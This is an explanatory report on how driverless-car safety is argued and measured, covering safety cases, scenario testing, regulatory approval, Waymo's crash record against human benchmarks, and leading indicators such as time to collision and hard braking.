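A safety case turns test results into an argument that others can challenge. Under UL 4600, a standard first published in 2020 with Koopman as its principal author, a developer states its safety claims, gives evidence for each one and looks for reasons the argument might fail, which engineers call defeaters. The standard doesn't set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests, so two good safety cases can look quite different.

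The table works through one claim, simplified from the kind of evidence Waymo uses.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car is at least as safe as a careful, competent driver when pedestrians step out from behind stopped vehicles |
| Argument | The car does at least as well as the modeled attentive driver in a representative set of such scenarios |
| Evidence | Simulation results, plus track tests with dummies that support the simulator |
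| Defeater | The modeled driver starts at the car's own speed, so the car can pass while approaching too fast |
| Repair | A second claim, with its own evidence, about approach speed near schools, queues and parked vehicles |

In this example, the claim could be false even if every simulation were accurate. More scenarios of the same type would not help, because they would share the same assumption. After adding the second claim, the developer could monitor approach speeds on the road as a safety performance indicator, a measure with a threshold that, when breached, indicates the claim may be wrong.

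Aurora, the automated trucking company, has published an outline of its safety case, whose top claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it: the vehicle is proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. "Fail-safe" covers what the truck does when something breaks, and "trustworthy" covers the company's management and openness. Favarò and colleagues explain that Waymo's safety case instead justifies the release process, so that any version which passes the review should be acceptably safe. This suits a company that releases software often, but a weakness in the review could affect every release.

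In April 2025, Aurora completed its safety case for driverless trucks between Dallas and Houston. A few weeks after the launch, it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of Paccar, the truck's manufacturer, which was concerned about prototype parts. Aurora maintained that its system didn't need the observer, so two companies with detailed knowledge of the same truck disagreed about whether it was ready to run without a human on board.

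ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise when nothing has broken. Waymo's car that slowed for floodwater and then drove into it is an example, since every component may have worked as designed. The standard separates known hazardous scenarios from unknown ones. For a known scenario, the developer estimates the risk, decides what level is tolerable and improves the system until the risk falls to that level. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) explains that for unknown scenarios, the developer needs enough confidence that the ones it has missed will not push the total risk past the limit. The developer can't test an unknown scenario directly, so this confidence has to come from varied testing and a falling rate of surprises.

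The developer has to turn a general limit on risk into tests with clear results. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the steps. The developer picks a benchmark, such as human crash statistics or an established system, derives an acceptable level of harm from it, and then sets pass marks for particular tests.

ISO 34502, which covers scenario testing, offers two kinds of goal. A developer can set a maximum rate for some hazardous behavior, or require the system to prevent any crash that a competent and careful human could prevent. Waymo combines the two. A low overall rate may hide one type of situation that the car handles badly, and good results in individual scenarios don't show how often the car will crash.

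To estimate a crash risk from scenarios, a developer has to know how common each one is. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) gives the basic method, which is to add up the following product over all scenarios in the operational design domain:

risk = exposure × probability of a crash × severity

Suppose scenario A occurs 100 times per million miles and the car crashes in 0.1 percent of cases, while scenario B occurs once per million miles and the car crashes half the time. A then causes 0.1 crashes per million miles and B causes 0.5. In a library with 1,000 versions of A and 10 of B, the software would pass about 99.4 percent of the tests, even though B causes five-sixths of the crashes on the road. Waymo's scenario library does not weight scenarios by how often they occur, so the company uses it to test abilities and estimates crash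 rates separately.

### Weak points in the testing

A simulator has to reproduce what the sensors would record, including their errors. Waymo uses recorded sensor data where it can and generates the rest. It also gives every software module a delay that the module exceeds only 5 percent of the time on real cars, which probably makes the simulated car react a little later than a real one. Repeating the evaluation about ten times changed the collision scores very little, usually by less than 1.5 percent of the scenarios in a group. This shows that the simulator's results are consistent, but they could still be inaccurate.

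The 70 track tests provide a more direct check. Waymo requires the simulator to predict at least as many collisions as happen on the track, and the simulated car to be level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. Both rules favor caution. But the first compares only totals, so the simulator could miss five real collisions, predict five that never happened, and still pass. Even if all 70 pairs matched, the true rate of disagreement could be about 4 percent, or more than 500 scenarios in a library of 13,000. That figure assumes the tests are a random sample of the library, but they only work with soft targets, such as pedestrian and cyclist dummies, and 52 percent of the scenarios involve vehicles.

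Simulated road users also have to behave realistically. In Waymo's scenario tests, the software can pass a test by swerving into the next lane, and the score does not account for whether a third vehicle would then have hit it. Kusano and colleagues say that estimating this would require predicting how other drivers react. They also describe a release that braked earlier and harder for pedestrians than the previous release, which had passed close to them. The new release had more simulated collisions, but Waymo judged it more cautious and still within the criteria. That judgment may well have been correct, but it shows how much a score depends on interpretation.

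The human benchmark needs testing too. UN rules use two models of a human driver to decide which collisions an automated car should have prevented. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) examines both. One model responds when measures such as the time to collision cross fixed thresholds. Real drivers react faster to a sudden event than to a gradual one, so fixed thresholds may suit one situation and not another. The test can pass poor software if the modeled driver is too slow, and may reject software that would have saved lives if the modeled driver is unrealistically quick.

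Unforeseen scenarios are even harder to assess. One in four of the simulated collisions from supervised driving was missing from Waymo's scenario library, and nearly half of the missing ones involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spots in new ways. Adding those events fixed known gaps but didn't show how many remained. It would be more informative to track the share of new events that the enlarged library fails to cover. If that share fell from 25 percent to 2 percent over similar amounts of driving, the library would be approaching completeness for the city where the driving took place.

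The scenario library also covers only emergencies that other people cause. A stopped school bus, a flooded road or a row of cones involves no surprising maneuver, so Waymo has to rely on other criteria for these cases, such as compliance with traffic rules. Its measure of stranded cars is an average, which can't show whether many cars will stop at the same time.

Each update raises these problems again. Favarò and colleagues explain that reviewers can reuse data from earlier releases if it remains relevant to how the new one behaves. Otherwise, Waymo would have to start over after every change. But to decide which data remains relevant, Waymo must know what the change affects. Waymo published the twelve criteria in May 2025. Its August update passed the company's checks but caused cars to drive past stopped school buses.

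A fixed library makes releases easy to compare, but engineers can also use it while developing the software. Over time, they may improve the software's results on those 13,000 scenarios more than its driving in general. Scenarios the developers never see would guard against this, especially if an outside body kept them.

Waymo's safety reviewers are independent of the teams whose methods they examine, but everyone involved works for a company that wants to launch. One team writes the safety case, the owners of each method check it, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This is far better than Uber's arrangement in 2018, when the head of operations was also the safety manager. However, Waymo has not published the full set of pass marks for its twelve criteria, so outsiders can judge whether the criteria are sensible but not how well a system must perform to meet them.

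### Who approves a launch

In the United States, no federal agency has to approve driving software before it carries passengers. Elsewhere, a government usually approves the type of vehicle first.

| Place | Who decides | What the decision covers |
|---|---|---|
| US, federal | The manufacturer | It certifies that the vehicle meets safety standards, which include no general test of driving ability |
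| California | The DMV, and the CPUC for paid rides | Permits for particular vehicles, roads and conditions |
| UN Regulation 157 | A national approval authority | Automated lane keeping, with a person ready to take over |
| European Union | A national approval authority, with local permission to operate | Fully automated vehicles, under a 2022 regulation |
| Britain | The national government, with local consent for taxi services | Vehicles and their operators, under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 |
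| China | National ministries and city governments | Vehicle models in national pilot programs, and local taxi permits |

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it finds a defect, and a vehicle that does not meet a federal standard needs an exemption. Otherwise the states decide which systems may drive. Arizona accepts a company's own statement that its cars comply with the law. California has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and serving the public. When Waymo wants to expand there, it needs approval from both the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The DMV approved an amendment to Waymo's permit on November 21, 2025, and Waymo attached that approval to its filing with the CPUC.

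UN regulations use type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle before sale and other participating countries accept the result. Regulation 157 took effect in 2021 and covers only a narrow kind of automation. In January 2026, a UN working group approved the draft of a much broader regulation on automated driving. The draft combines a safety case, an audit of the company's safety management, tests, and monitoring after launch. The UN approach requires performance at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, so authorities have to define that driver.

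Britain's act uses a similar standard and makes a company legally responsible for how an authorized vehicle drives itself. The government planned to bring the full system into force in late 2027 and to allow pilot taxi services earlier, under a separate permit scheme. Chinese authorities can quickly limit expansion, as they did when they stopped issuing robotaxi permits after the Wuhan stoppage.

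Outside approval lets someone other than the developer look for defeaters (reasons the safety argument may be wrong) before launch. Regulators can still miss one, because they rely heavily on the company's own simulations and may have fewer experts than the company. California amended Waymo's permit in November 2025 and barred Waymo's cars from freeways a year later.

Approval at launch also becomes less informative as the software changes. UN rules require a manufacturer to return to the authority when an update affects what the authority approved, but the manufacturer has to recognize the effect first. Waymo's engineers could have honestly described the August 2025 update as an improvement in prediction, with no reason to mention school buses.

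## What the crash record shows and how much driving it takes to know

Testing before launch predicts how safe a driverless car will be, and the crash record is the main check on that prediction. Crash rates are lagging indicators because they count harm that has already happened. Among US operators of driverless cars, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate. On city streets, its cars have a far lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, but the size of the difference depends heavily on how the comparison is made. There is still little evidence on deaths.

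### Waymo's own results

Waymo's latest figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with the number human drivers would have had over the same distance. The last column of the table shows which reductions are consistent with the counts, allowing only for chance and treating the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo's crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
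|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, but average drivers would have had about 58, so luck can't plausibly explain the gap.

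Waymo's reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as its mileage has grown. It was 80 percent in a 2024 paper on the company's first 7.1 million driverless miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), and 82 percent over 220 million miles in an update from Waymo (2026). Over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections, according to the company's newest peer-reviewed study (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2025). Waymo largely attributes the intersection result to how its cars respond to drivers who run red lights.

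Waymo researchers wrote these papers, but the company also publishes its mileage and a list of the crashes it counted, so others can repeat the calculation. To keep the comparison consistent, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police records don't count untouched vehicles either. As a result, if a Waymo car makes two other drivers swerve into each other, the crash won't appear in these results.

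### How to build a human benchmark

A fair benchmark for human drivers should cover the same places and kinds of road that the automated cars drive on. Waymo uses police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It excludes freeways because its cars have driven only a limited distance on them. It gives more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates are generally higher in dense areas. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages.

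NHTSA estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes, whereas Waymo must report even an alleged injury. Waymo therefore raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without this correction, human drivers would be expected to have 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 82 to 74 percent. That is outside the interval in the table, so the correction affects the result more than chance does. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage a little.

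The two rates also have to measure the same thing. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. A fleet that crashed as often as everyone else would look nearly 80 percent worse if it were compared with the first.

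Waymo compares its cars with all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. That is the right benchmark for estimating how the cars change today's roads, but people could reasonably expect a company to do better than a drunk driver. Suppose, with invented numbers, that impaired and distracted drivers cover 10 percent of the miles and have 40 percent of the injury crashes. The other drivers then have 60 percent of the crashes over 90 percent of the miles, so their crash rate is two-thirds of the average. Waymo's reduction compared with them would be 73 percent. The real figure is unknown because nobody has good data on how many miles sober, attentive people drive. Waymo's simulated attentive driver can't be used to estimate it, because that model only covers responses to individual emergencies.

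Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because they have nobody inside to injure. This probably explains only a small part of the result, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and the airbag reduction is also 82 percent. But empty miles add to the risk that a passenger's trip creates for everyone. Nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have no passenger. If that were true everywhere, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes, including those of empty cars, for every million miles driven with a passenger. The human rate is 3.8, so the reduction would be 64 percent. Human-driven taxis also drive empty between fares, unlike private cars.

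### An independent check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US car insurers, has made the most useful independent comparison with human drivers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the descriptions of 736 crashes that driverless-car companies had reported to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police, setting aside the car's expensive sensors and company name. This excludes minor scrapes and avoids having to correct the human data for unreported crashes. Two of the three researchers had to agree on each case, and they discussed any case where they did not.

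They judged that 159 of the crashes would, or might, have been reported. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same metropolitan areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower (95% interval 60 to 75 percent). Waymo's injury crash rate was 81 percent lower, very close to the company's own figure.

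The 68 percent figure depends on the researchers' judgment about severity. If they had counted only the 25 clearest cases, Waymo's rate would have been 88 percent lower than the human rate. If they had divided the raw federal count, all 372 reports involving driverless Waymo cars, by the mileage, it would have been 83 percent higher. That last comparison would be unfair because it includes even minor Waymo crashes but only human crashes serious enough for a police report.

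Teoh and colleagues relied on Waymo for the mileage data, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier written a checklist for such studies with several Waymo researchers. Neither fact is a strong reason to doubt the results, but the study is not a fully independent check.

The results vary more by city. Waymo's police-reportable crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Streetsblog USA (2026), which considers the average human driver far too low a standard, suggested that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco figure. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3 percent higher, but that figure is based on only two crashes in 555,000 miles, which is too little data to show much.

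The human benchmarks explain much of the difference in San Francisco. The table gives human injury crashes per million miles. The middle column removes Waymo's correction for unreported crashes, to make Waymo's figures comparable with the institute's.

| City | Waymo's benchmark | Without the correction | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.69 | 1.75 |
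| Austin | 3.25 | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 4.56 | 1.28 |

The two benchmarks almost match in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's is more than three times as high as IIHS's. IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly stayed in the city itself. Waymo's approach is better in principle, because it compares the cars with people driving on the same streets. But the gap is large, and IIHS noticed an abrupt change in San Francisco's official mileage in 2024, which may be a data error.

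San Francisco strongly affects the national result because it accounts for 30 percent of Waymo's miles but 54 percent of the injury crashes expected of human drivers. Using the IIHS rate for San Francisco, adjusted for unreported crashes, would lower Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82 percent to 71 percent. Without that adjustment in any city, the reduction would still be 57 percent. That figure is too low, because Waymo's 183 crashes include minor injuries that many people would never report.

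### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are another source of evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. The reinsurance company Swiss Re led two studies of claims that other people made against Waymo for damage or injury, and Waymo researchers were co-authors. Unlike the crash rates, these claims partly reflect who was at fault. The first study covered 3.8 million miles and found 76 percent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims.

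The second covered 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), property damage claims were 88 percent lower and injury claims 92 percent lower than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving recent models, which often have features such as automatic emergency braking, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage.

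Claims also have weaknesses. People may be quicker to claim against a large company than against a neighbor, which would make Waymo look worse, and some injuries lead to claims only months later. But police records have different weaknesses, so it is reassuring that both show a large reduction.

### Other operators

Waymo's results may not apply to other companies. IIHS counted 41 police-reportable crashes involving driverless Cruise cars but lacked the mileage to calculate a rate. Cruise's cars had driven a little over five million miles by the time of its 2023 recall, which implies about eight crashes per million miles. This rough estimate is about six times Waymo's rate and twice the human rate.

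An earlier comparison in San Francisco, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), also found a higher crash rate for Cruise than for Waymo, but it had only about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Test cars with a safety driver crashed about as often as human drivers, but that result reflects the person and the software together.

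For Zoox, IIHS found ten police-reportable crashes, most or all of them with a person supervising, but again no mileage. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not miles driven, as IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains. The estimated crash rate for Tesla's taxis changes tenfold depending on which of the company's announced mileages is used. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the need for mileage by comparing the mix of crash types across all companies that report. This can show that a company has an unusually large share of rear-end collisions, for instance, but not how often its cars crash.

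### How many miles a rare event requires

Deaths are so rare that even a fleet with none may not have driven far enough to show that it is safer. Suppose a fleet's true death rate is r per mile, and that deaths occur independently. The chance of having none in n miles is then e^(−rn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that chance to 5 percent:

e^(−rn) = 0.05

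rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3

r ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical rule of three, if no events occur in n miles, one can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n per mile. For example, the first insurance study found no injury claims in 3.8 million miles, but the true rate could still have been as high as 0.8 per million miles, and the larger study did find some injury claims.

In 2016, the research organization RAND applied the same reasoning to deaths. The US rate was then 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have had to drive about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death to show that its rate was lower.

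The number of miles needed rises as human drivers get safer. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a fatality rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles. That may be slightly too high, because the first half of the year can be safer than the second. In 2025, the rate was 1.05 for the first half and 1.10 for the whole year, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. At 1.10, the requirement is about 273 million miles.

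Waymo had almost reached that distance by the end of June. At the pace since then, its total was probably around 380 million miles by early December, more than either figure requires. But the calculation works only for a fleet with no deaths. A fleet with a death rate 80 percent below the national rate would still have a 45 percent chance of failing this test by having at least one death in 294 million miles.

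### What the record shows about deaths

The national death rate is also a poor match for city taxis. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts deaths per vehicle mile, although a fatal crash often involves more than one vehicle. The data from Teoh and colleagues allow a closer comparison. In Waymo's metropolitan areas, excluding freeways, 4,895 human-driven vehicles were involved in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, so about 136 million miles without involvement in a fatal crash would be enough to show a lower rate.

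Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied. Average drivers would have had only about 1.1 over that distance, and a fleet no safer than average would still have had none about a third of the time.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately for the full 271.3 million miles because, it says, it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Any fatal crashes are included among its three crashes with serious injury or death, so that count contains at most three. The table shows how much the answer depends on how many of the three were fatal.

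| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Clearly below the local human rate of 2.2? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 | Yes |
| 2 | 2.3 | No |
| 3 | 2.9 | No |

None of the upper bounds is below the national rate of 1.02. The local rate of 2.2 may also be too high for a fair comparison, because Waymo's cars drive on slower streets. Nearly half of their crashes in the IIHS study happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes.

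Because fatal crashes are so few, a single ambiguous one can change the conclusion. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) reported that a man in Dallas died in August after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo car in the opposite lane. If a comparison that ignores fault included his death, it would count the same as the death of a pedestrian whom a Waymo car ran over on an empty street. Each fatal crash therefore needs to be investigated individually as well as counted in the total.

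The crash record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes on city streets, including serious ones. Their death rate is probably lower too, because most fatal collisions are more severe versions of those that injure people, but the direct evidence on deaths can't yet confirm this.

### What a good average can hide

A dangerous new defect may barely change the average injury rate. Suppose a software update causes one additional injury every 10 million miles. Waymo's injury rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.77 per million miles, which is 80 percent below the rate for human drivers instead of 82 percent. At 6 million miles a week, the defect would injure someone about every 12 days. The cars that passed stopped school buses didn't hit anyone, so that defect had no effect on the crash rate.

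Waymo combines the miles from all its software versions. It argues that researchers routinely do this for other safety features and that dividing the data would leave too few crashes to analyze. Much of the driving is also recent, with roughly a third of the miles coming from the first half of 2026. These are good reasons to combine the data when asking whether the cars have reduced injuries so far, but they give less reason to trust the next update, because the old miles are evidence only about behavior that the update doesn't change.

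The new release has to build up its own record, which takes longer for more serious outcomes. In four weeks, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week covers 24 million. At Waymo's usual rates, it would have about 16 injury crashes over that distance and a 1-in-4 chance of a serious one. If the update doubled both rates, the company would probably notice the increase to about 32 injury crashes, but it could not detect the change in serious crashes because there would most likely still be none.

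A good national average can also hide a poor safety record in one city. Atlanta accounts for only 3 percent of Waymo's miles, so if Waymo's cars there had crashed as often as human drivers, the company's overall reduction in injury crashes would still have been 77 percent. Waymo actually reports 87 percent fewer injury crashes in Atlanta, though this is based on only about seven crashes.

Waymo also reports 100 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the same distance in Los Angeles, so having none is strong evidence that Waymo's rate is lower. The evidence from Atlanta is weaker, because human drivers would have had only about two, and an average group of them would have had none about 15 percent of the time. Waymo has driven too few miles in newer cities such as Denver and Tampa to include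 them in the comparison.

The average can also fall while one group becomes less safe. Suppose crashes that injure cyclists doubled from 65 to 130, while all other injury crashes fell by 85 percent. The total would still be 73 percent lower. Waymo's own data show a large reduction for cyclists, but Teoh and colleagues found three crashes with cyclists in 50 million miles, a rate 19 percent higher than for human drivers. Their interval runs from 62 percent lower to almost four times the human rate, so their result hardly contradicts Waymo's larger count. Fifty million miles is too little driving to estimate the risk to one kind of road user precisely.

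Rear-end crashes are a better-documented weak point. They make up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and they fell by only 48 percent. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rarely drove into the vehicle ahead, but other drivers hit them from behind 13 times in two-vehicle crashes. That rate was 40 percent below the rate for human drivers, though the difference could be due to chance. These figures suggest that people in other cars are still safer around a Waymo than around an average driver, but that they benefit less than pedestrians do.

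These statistics don't have separate categories for road crews or children boarding school buses. Both groups are small, so even a large increase in their risk would barely change the total.

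## Measures that can warn before a crash

A fleet may have to drive for months after an update before its crash record shows whether the update was harmful. Leading indicators can change sooner because they count events that are much more common than crashes, such as near misses and traffic violations. But most of these events harm nobody, so an operator needs a reason to believe that an increase in them predicts more crashes.

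RAND proposed four tests for measures that can warn before a crash, in a 2018 framework that Uber's self-driving unit helped to fund. A measure should be valid, meaning that it tracks actual safety, and reliable, meaning that different people measuring the same driving get the same answer. It should also be practical to collect and hard to manipulate. Every measure below fails at least one of these tests in some circumstances, so an operator needs several measures.

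### Near misses

The most common near-miss measure is time to collision, which is how long two road users have before they hit each other if neither changes speed or direction:

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

A car 20 meters from a stopped van and approaching at 10 meters per second has 2 seconds left before it hits the van. An operator can record the shortest time left in each encounter and count how many per thousand encounters fall below a threshold. Salah, Li and Wang (2026) give 1.5 seconds as a common threshold in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control*. *AgentDrive* (2026), a benchmark of simulated driving scenarios, uses 1 second. An encounter with a shortest time of 1.2 seconds therefore counts as a near miss only under the 1.5-second threshold.

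The same time to collision can also be safe at one speed and too short at another. Suppose a car takes one second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 10 m/s with a gap of 20 meters, the time to collision is 2 seconds, and the car needs about 17 meters to stop, so it stops short of the van. At 20 m/s with a gap of 40 meters, the time to collision is still 2 seconds, but the car needs about 49 meters and hits the van. Dividing the available distance by the stopping distance distinguishes the two cases, giving about 1.2 at the lower speed and 0.8 at the higher one.

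The formula also misses some dangers. A car following 5 meters behind a truck at the same freeway speed isn't closing the gap, so the formula gives no time to collision, even though the car would probably hit the truck if the truck braked hard. For crossing paths, newer versions predict where each road user's outline will be and find the earliest moment the outlines overlap. Salah and colleagues cite a study in which the simple formula differed from this method by about 20 percent, even for values below 1.5 seconds.

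Post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another arriving there, is often better for crossings. An operator can count low values per crossing encounter. If a pedestrian steps out of the car's lane and the car passes the same point 1.2 seconds later, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. The measure requires no assumption about future movement, but its value is known only after the encounter, so it can reveal a trend but can't trigger braking. It also doesn't show how the gap arose. The car may have slowed and passed calmly behind the pedestrian, or the pedestrian may have jumped out of the way. Some researchers count values up to 6 seconds. A car at 25 mph travels 67 meters in that time, so their totals will include many harmless crossings.

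Both measures depend on accurate tracking. If a car is 16 meters from an obstacle and closing at 10 m/s, it has 1.6 seconds before a collision. If the tracker overestimates the closing speed by 1 m/s, the calculated time drops to 1.45 seconds and the encounter is counted as a near miss. Salah and colleagues point out that tracking errors tend to cluster where two road users are negotiating who goes first, which is also where near misses happen.

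More seriously, the software may not recognize a danger at all. In Tempe, Uber's software predicted until 1.5 seconds before impact that Elaine Herzberg would stay out of the car's lane. A near-miss log based on those predictions would have shown nothing unusual until then. Operators should look for near misses in the raw sensor data afterward, using separate software or human reviewers. Roadside sensors would provide an even more independent check.

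Researchers can use extreme value theory to estimate crash risk from near misses. They take the most dangerous values, such as the lowest time to collision in each period, fit a statistical curve to them and extend the curve to zero, where a collision occurs. Salah and colleagues describe a 2025 study that applied this method to data from automated vehicles on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

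This method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible for a car that habitually brakes late, but less so for one that usually keeps its distance and occasionally fails to detect a person. *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) raises the related objection that measures like time to collision are based on assumptions about motion rather than calibrated against real collisions.

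### Hard braking and traffic violations

Hard braking means slowing down more sharply than a set threshold, and operators usually count it per mile. Li, Shahane and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, published the largest recent validation study, *From Lagging to Leading* (2026). They compared hard braking recorded through Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 166,000 road segments in California and Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many segments as crashes did, so it can provide information sooner.

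Road segments with more hard braking also had more crashes in both Virginia and California, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as road type and ramps. But the relationship was much stronger in Virginia. If the model uses natural logarithms, a doubling of hard braking corresponds to about 17 percent more crashes in Virginia and only 1.4 percent more in California. An increase that is a useful warning in Virginia could therefore be almost meaningless in California.

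*Measuring Braking Behavior Using Vehicle Tracking and Camera-to-Satellite Homography Rectification* (2026) cites a study of eight intersections with traffic lights. Hard braking there correlated strongly with rear-end crashes over four and a half years, especially when it happened more than 400 feet before the stop line. *The Harsh Truth* (2026) mapped 3.4 million harsh braking and acceleration events in Milan and found that they reflected the street layout. A fleet that expands into a district with more difficult streets could therefore record more hard braking even if its software stayed the same.

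All these studies compare places. A difficult freeway merge causes both hard braking and crashes, but that doesn't mean a software release that brakes harder on the same roads will crash more. Braking hard may prevent a crash when a child runs into the road. Uber deliberately reduced hard braking with a one-second delay, and its car hit Herzberg without braking hard. It is better to use the measure to compare the same road segments before and after an update, and to review a sample of events to see what the cars were braking for.

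The evidence on traffic violations comes from human drivers. RAND cites studies in which people with more violations went on to have more crashes, and the link was strongest for failing to yield and disobeying signals. RAND assumes that the link could hold for automated vehicles but acknowledges that it might not. A person who runs red lights may be careless in general, but software may run them because of one narrow fault and otherwise drive well. Violations may therefore be a weak predictor of a fleet's overall crash rate but still a good guide to a particular hazard.

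Operators should count traffic violations per opportunity, such as per red light or per stopped school bus, using the car's own data where possible, because police tickets cover only violations that an officer sees or a camera records. A few violations, such as crossing a solid line to avoid a crash, are the safest choice.

Operators need to count each kind of violation separately, because in a combined total a fall in minor speeding could hide a rise in red-light running. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* lists running red lights among the possible "risk hot spots" for driverless cars, along with greater danger to construction workers and driving into floodwater.

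### Signals from inside the driving system

An operator can also measure how well the parts of its system are working. The table gives six such measures.

| Measure | What the operator counts | Counted per | A way it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late or changing classification | Objects whose label arrives late or keeps changing | Road user encountered | A change from "car" to "van" is usually harmless |
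| Prediction error | Distance between predicted and actual positions a few seconds later | Prediction near the car's path | Easy predictions dominate the average |
| Driving outside the operational design domain | Entries into excluded roads or conditions | Storm, closure or similar occasion | A wider domain lowers the count |
| Remote assistance requests | Requests, late answers and wrong answers | Mile for requests, request for answers | Software may ask less because it is overconfident |
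| Interventions | Takeovers by a safety driver | Supervised mile | Cautious drivers take over more often |
| Failed stops | Stops in a dangerous place, or followed by unsafe movement | Attempted stop | Many easy stops hide a few bad ones |

The evidence for these measures comes mainly from individual crashes and incidents, and is weaker than a correlation across a fleet would be. In the Tempe crash, Uber's software kept changing the label it gave Herzberg. If Uber had tracked label changes, it might have found the problem during an earlier, harmless encounter with someone crossing away from a crosswalk. But tracking label changes is useful only if a later stage of the software depends on the label. In the Cruise crash, losing the label "pedestrian" did not affect the car's response after the impact.

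Operators should count large prediction errors as well as calculate the average error. Suppose the position predicted for three seconds ahead is usually wrong by 0.5 meters. If the software expects a pedestrian to stand still but the pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s, the error is 4.2 meters, more than the width of a lane. If such mistakes double from 1 in 100 predictions to 2 in 100, the average error rises by less than 4 centimeters.

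A car cannot easily record when it drives outside its operational design domain. If it doesn't recognize a closed lane, for example, it won't log that it has entered one. The operator therefore has to compare the car's route afterward with outside information, such as weather records and road-closure schedules.

A fall in remote assistance requests could mean that the software has improved or that it has become overconfident. The operator can find out which by reviewing situations in which the car didn't request help. It should also check the answers that cars receive. In January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin after remote assistance gave the wrong answer to an appropriate question, an error that a count of requests would not have revealed. The operator should also track how long cars wait for answers, since the San Francisco blackout showed that delays matter.

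RAND notes that the number of takeovers depends on the safety drivers' training and tolerance for risk. Simulating what would have happened without each takeover makes the count depend on the simulator instead. The count can also fall partly because drivers have become complacent about the automation.

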